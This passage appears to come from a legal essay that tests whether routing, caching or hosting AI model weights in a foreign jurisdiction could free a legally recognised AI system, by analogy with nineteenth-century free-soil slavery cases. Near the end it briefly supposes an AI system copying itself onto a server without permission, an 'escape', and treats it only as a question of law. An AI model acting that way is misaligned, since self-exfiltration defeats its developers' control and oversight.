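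The argument therefore fails at its first premise today, but a future legislature could change that. Chesterman believes that most legal systems could give AI systems some kind of legal personality, but that none has to and, for now, none should. Alexander and colleagues also want current systems to remain legal objects, but they tentatively conclude that the law would be more coherent if it recognised some advanced future systems as persons in their own right. The other premises are worth testing, assuming that one country has recognised AI systems as persons.

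### What it means for weights to be in a place

When someone asks a language model a question, a computer loads the weights into the memory of its chips and uses them in a long series of calculations. The weights normally stay the same throughout, while the text of the conversation and the intermediate results stored for it change. One copy of the weights can serve many conversations at once, and a company can run thousands of copies.

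Sending a copy is quick. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, which here means one trillion weights, and each takes up 8 bits. The whole file is 8 trillion bits, or about 1 terabyte. A connection that carries 100 gigabits a second can send it in 80 seconds:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 100,000,000,000 bits per second = 80 seconds

A real transfer would usually take longer, because the file would share the connection with other traffic.

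During the transfer, no country along the route ever holds the whole model. The sender's computer divides the file into hundreds of millions of small packets, and each router passes a packet on in a fraction of a second. Light takes about 2.5 milliseconds to travel through 500 kilometres of glass fibre, so if every packet crossed a country that wide, the cable there would contain about 31 megabytes of the file at any moment, or 0.003 per cent of it. If the sender has encrypted the file, nobody along the route can read that portion.

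A computer may keep a temporary copy, called a cache, partway along the route, close to where someone will need it. Software usually deletes the cache automatically after a set time or when space runs short.

A running model can also occupy many machines at once. If each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, a terabyte of weights needs at least thirteen chips. Engineers may put different layers of the model on different chips or divide the work of each layer among several. The chips constantly exchange results, so engineers normally keep them in one building. But they could place seven chips in one country and six in another, and then neither group could run the model alone.

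The freedom suits never raised this problem, because a person such as Dred Scott could not be partly in Illinois and partly in another state. Alexander and colleagues mention, but do not answer, a related question from the philosopher Daniel Dennett about which court would have jurisdiction over a robot whose body was in one town and whose thinking took place on a server elsewhere.

### Which copy would be the person

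Anyone deciding where an AI system was would first have to decide what counted as the system. Alexander and colleagues ask which instance would be the legal person if a company ran several copies of a model, whether a retrained model would be the same person, and whose obligations would survive if a company merged two systems. They note that a system like ChatGPT is an abstract mathematical model that may run on a different server each time. Partly for this reason, they would reserve personhood for systems that are "suitably individuated", meaning that one can tell where one system ends and another begins.

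They do not choose among the possible answers, but the result depends on which one is right. Suppose the person is the pattern of numbers, just as a novel is the same novel in every printed copy. The same person would then be in every country where someone stored the file, and it would be hard to say that this person had ever travelled.

If each copy is a separate person, a copy on a server in the forum could count as present there, even while nobody was using it. But that would also mean that a person lives on a backup disk nobody has ever loaded, which is odd. On another view, the person exists only while a computer is running the model. Stored weights would then be more like instructions for making a person, and sending them through a country would not bring a person into it.

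The third view, or a version of the second that requires the copy to be running, fits the old cases best. Missouri's judges freed people who had lived or worked on free soil, and a stored file does neither. If this is right, hosting could matter only when machines in the forum ran the model, and routing could not free an AI system.

### Four arrangements under the old rules

The thresholds can still be tested by assuming that the forum treats every complete or partial copy of the weights as a person present there. The table also assumes that the owner chose to send the weights there and holds them as property at home.

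| Arrangement | New York after 1841: any voluntary entry | Massachusetts after 1836: a temporary visit | Pennsylvania before 1847: more than six months | Missouri before 1852: living, working or lingering there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights cross the forum in 80 seconds | Uncertain | Undecided | Not free | Not free |
| A cache keeps a copy for two days | Free | Probably free | Not free | Free if the copy serves users there |
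| A company leases a server for seven months to run the model | Free | Free | Free after six months | Free |
| A user in the forum gets answers from a server abroad | Not free | Not free | Not free | Not free |

New York's rule might not cover an 80-second transmission by cable. The rule freed the eight people whom the Lemmons brought ashore for one night, but Judge Denio was not prepared to say that a court could free slaves aboard a coasting vessel that was only passing through the state's waters. Packets in a cable are more like the people aboard such a vessel than the people the Lemmons brought ashore.

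The reason for caching a copy of the weights matters more than how long it is kept. Holding a copy only until the next part of the journey is like the Lemmons' night between ships, but a copy kept to give local customers faster answers is there to work. Missouri's judges thought two days of paid work in Illinois could be enough to free Julia, and a heavily used copy might answer thousands of paying customers in that time.

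The seven-month lease is the clearest case, because the model has a fixed place in the forum and does regular work there. If the lease began on 1 March, Pennsylvania's limit would pass on 1 September. A strict judge might not wait that long, because Pennsylvania exempted only domestic slaves who attended a traveller or sojourner, and a company that sells its model's answers to local businesses is hard to call a traveller. If the company also had a permanent office in the forum, it might count as a resident and have no grace period.

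Serving a user in the forum from a server abroad gives the AI system no claim to freedom, because only her question and the answer cross the border. This is so even though the company may earn as much from her as from a customer near its server. Missouri's judges took a similar view of a man whose owner lived in Illinois but kept him at work in Missouri, and he remained a slave. If the forum objected to this trade, it would need another kind of law, perhaps one like the American ban on importing goods made with forced labour.

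### How other laws treat data in transit

Lawmakers have already had to decide when a country's law applies to data that crosses it. The European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995 covered companies outside the Union that used equipment inside it to process personal data, except when the equipment was used only for transit. So French data-protection law would not apply to an American firm merely because its messages to Turkey passed through a cable in France.

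The General Data Protection Regulation replaced the directive in 2018 and abandoned the test based on equipment. It covers organisations established in the Union, and also foreign ones that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. It can therefore apply to a company that serves a user in Madrid from a computer in Texas. Courts in the free soil cases, by contrast, considered where the enslaved person had been rather than where the customers were.

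American export rules also treat passage differently from arrival. If an exporter sends controlled goods to Japan through Singapore, the rules generally treat them as an export to Japan. Sending or storing unclassified software or technology is not an export if it stays encrypted to an approved standard from sender to recipient and nobody deliberately stores it in Russia or certain other restricted countries. Data moving through the internet does not count as stored. Under this kind of rule, the 80-second transfer would not matter, and even an encrypted backup might not.

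The closest match to transit, sojourn and residence comes from European law on whether internet companies are liable for what their users send. The Electronic Commerce Directive of 2000 separated "mere conduit", "caching" and "hosting", and the Digital Services Act of 2022 kept the three categories. A conduit may store information briefly, but for no longer than the transmission reasonably requires. Missouri's judges applied almost the same test to travellers in Illinois, who could wait for a flooded river to fall but could not stay longer than necessary.

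These examples show that an exception for transit is practical. Without one, every country along a cable could apply its law to whatever passed through. But the rules are weak evidence about personhood, because lawmakers wrote them to protect privacy, keep technology from rivals or decide who answers for illegal content. The encryption rule makes sense for secrets because nobody can use a secret they cannot read, but it would not make sense for a captive, who is still held captive when moved in a locked carriage.

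A court that believed a person was inside the cable would therefore have little reason to copy these exceptions, since Shaw's reasoning in *Aves* did not depend on how long Med stayed. The better reason to ignore a transfer is that packets passing through a country are not a person.

### Whether the owner sent them

A company that leases a server in the forum and uploads its model there has made the same kind of choice as a slaveholder who took an enslaved person to Boston. Routing is different because network equipment normally determines the path, and the sender may not know which countries the packets will cross.

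The company could argue that it was like an owner whose ship a storm had driven into New York. Denio thought that such an owner would not have "brought" her slaves into the state. The argument would be convincing if a damaged cable had unexpectedly diverted the traffic, but less convincing if the company knew that its traffic crossed the forum every day.

Cloud companies often let customers choose where to keep their data. If a customer agreed to let its provider move copies wherever there was room, a judge could presume that the customer had accepted the legal consequences. In *Frank v. Powell*, Louisiana's judges made a similar presumption about an owner who took a boy to Cincinnati.

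A business that had permission to use the model in Virginia might also copy it to the forum without asking the developer. That is closer to *Henry v. Ball*, in which Sally Henry lost because the woman who took her to Washington had only hired her. Theft is a simpler case because if hackers stole the weights, the developer did not consent to anything, though it would be strange if the forum let the hackers keep the AI system as their property.

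An AI system might also copy itself onto a server in the forum without anyone's permission, which in nineteenth-century terms would be an escape. American free states had a federal duty to return runaways, but Canada had no duty to send back George, Henry and Reuben. A forum without such a duty would have no reason to treat an escaped system worse than one whose owner had sent it.

But an escape by copying leaves the original in place, so the developer could go on using its model as before, whereas Graham lost three musicians. The developer's complaint would be closer to that of a company whose secret formula had leaked.

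### Habeas corpus for an AI system

Alexander and colleagues list habeas corpus, life, due process and freedom from slavery among the rights that people hold in their own right. They propose legal standing for some future AI systems on the same basis, but do not describe how a writ of habeas corpus would work for a computer program.

Without a new statute, a habeas corpus petition for an AI system would probably fail. In 2015, in a case brought by the Nonhuman Rights Project, a New York judge wrote that there is "no 'in-between' position of personhood" in the law. In 2022 the New York Court of Appeals, which had ruled for the eight people the Lemmons had enslaved, rejected a petition for an elephant called Happy by five votes to two. The majority held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings.

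Even if the forum allowed the petition, someone would have to learn that the weights were there. Abolitionists in Boston and New York watched for enslaved travellers, but bystanders cannot see a file arrive at a data centre. Louis Napoleon acted within a day of the Lemmons' arrival, which would be far too late for an 80-second transfer.

Registration might help. Alexander and colleagues suggest that governments could give a recognised AI system an "existence certificate", modelled on a passport or nationality certificate. A forum could also require companies to report every copy they hosted, although Alexander and colleagues do not propose this.

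The next difficulty is deciding whom to sue. The owner of the data centre might truthfully answer that he has encrypted files but does not know what they contain. Passmore Williamson went to prison after telling a judge that Jane Johnson had never been in his custody, but everyone knew who she was. A court would probably do better to summon the company that holds the decryption key.

A court would have to do more than discharge the AI system, because it runs only while someone supplies it with chips and electricity. An adult freed in Boston could leave the courtroom, find work and rent a room. A useful order for an AI system might forbid the company to delete or export the copy, place it with a guardian, and say who pays for the server. Shaw made a similar arrangement for Med, who was too young to live alone, but a child needs such an arrangement only until she grows up.

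The wait for a hearing would be easier to manage for an AI system than for a human prisoner, whose life cannot be paused. Alexander and colleagues argue that people may be able to switch off an AI system for a time without violating any right it has to continue existing. A judge could then order everyone to leave the copy unused until the hearing.

The judge might also want to know whether the AI system wished to stay. Shaw let capable adults choose for themselves, and a court could question a copy without the company present. But the company would already have shaped the copy's answers through training, so the copy's position is closer to that of Anson, the boy whose wishes Shaw disregarded, than to Betty's. Two instances of the same model can also answer the same question differently, and no rule determines which instance's answer counts for both.

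### Rotation in eighty seconds

The Washingtons had to arrange journeys to Trenton and Mount Vernon, invent excuses and hope nobody in the household would guess the reason. A company that wanted to avoid a six-month limit could set a program to delete its copy in the forum after five months and send a new one from abroad. This would take a few minutes, cost very little and need nobody's cooperation.

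Pennsylvania's court let each absence restart the six months. A legislature could prevent this by adding separate stays together, as Alexandria did, but that method assumes the same person keeps coming back. If every copy is a separate person, no copy has spent more than five months in the forum, and none has repeat stays to add together. A cumulative limit would work only if the law treated successive copies as one person or counted the company's use of the model in the forum.

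Time limits therefore work poorly for weights. A jurisdiction that wanted to prevent evasion could free a copy on arrival, or free it only if the company regularly did business with the model on local machines. Under the second test, packets passing through a cable would not count, but a company could not avoid the rule by replacing its copy every few months.

A rule against removal would not cover deletion, because a deleted copy no longer exists anywhere. The Pennsylvania amendment of 1788 fined owners £75 for certain removals, but the people removed were still alive. If the forum regards each copy as a person, it can hardly treat deletion as a lesser offence than removal. Yet companies routinely delete copies when they change servers, and a law that treated this as killing would make ordinary hosting almost impossible.

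### The copy at home

If a court in the forum frees a copy on a local server, the company still has the original in its own country and can keep using it. Even the most generous southern decisions would not help the original. Lydia won in Kentucky because her owner's right had ended while she lived in Indiana. The original never left home, so nothing would have interrupted the company's right to it.

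An advocate could answer that all the copies are one person, so freeing one copy frees them all. A single upload could then end the company's rights everywhere. Judge Scott thought it humiliating for Missouri to take its citizens' property because of what had happened in Illinois, even though the man in that case had lived there. A home court would have more reason to object to a foreign law that freed a system running in the home state all along.

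The freed copy might also leave the forum, perhaps because the company took it home in defiance of the court. Judges in slavery cases disagreed about whether people freed in this way became slaves again when they returned to a slave state. Chesterman thinks that if one state gave AI systems legal personality, others would probably recognise it. This is plausible if the status is like a company's, since courts routinely recognise foreign companies, but less likely if it takes away somebody's property.

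Routing or hosting model weights is least likely to make an AI system free in Utah or Idaho, whose governments are barred from recognising AI personhood. Denio reasoned in *Lemmon* that judges cannot extend comity once their own legislature has refused it, and Utah's legislature has already refused it for AI systems.

A judgment from another American state might be harder to ignore than a statute. The Constitution requires states to give "full faith and credit" to one another's court judgments, and today they must usually enforce a final one even if they dislike the policy behind it. An AI system that had won its freedom against its owner in another state could rely on this in Utah. Utah would argue that software cannot be a party to a lawsuit there, and no court has decided the question. The constitutional requirement would not cover a judgment from a foreign country, which American courts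 recognise as a matter of comity.

Alexander and colleagues expect countries to disagree about the personhood and citizenship of AI systems, and cite the contrast between Saudi Arabia and Utah as an early sign. They want the United Nations to guide a common system of registration. An agreement on such a system could settle which countries must honour a certificate, but its drafters would first have to decide whether a certificate applied to one copy or to every copy of the same weights.
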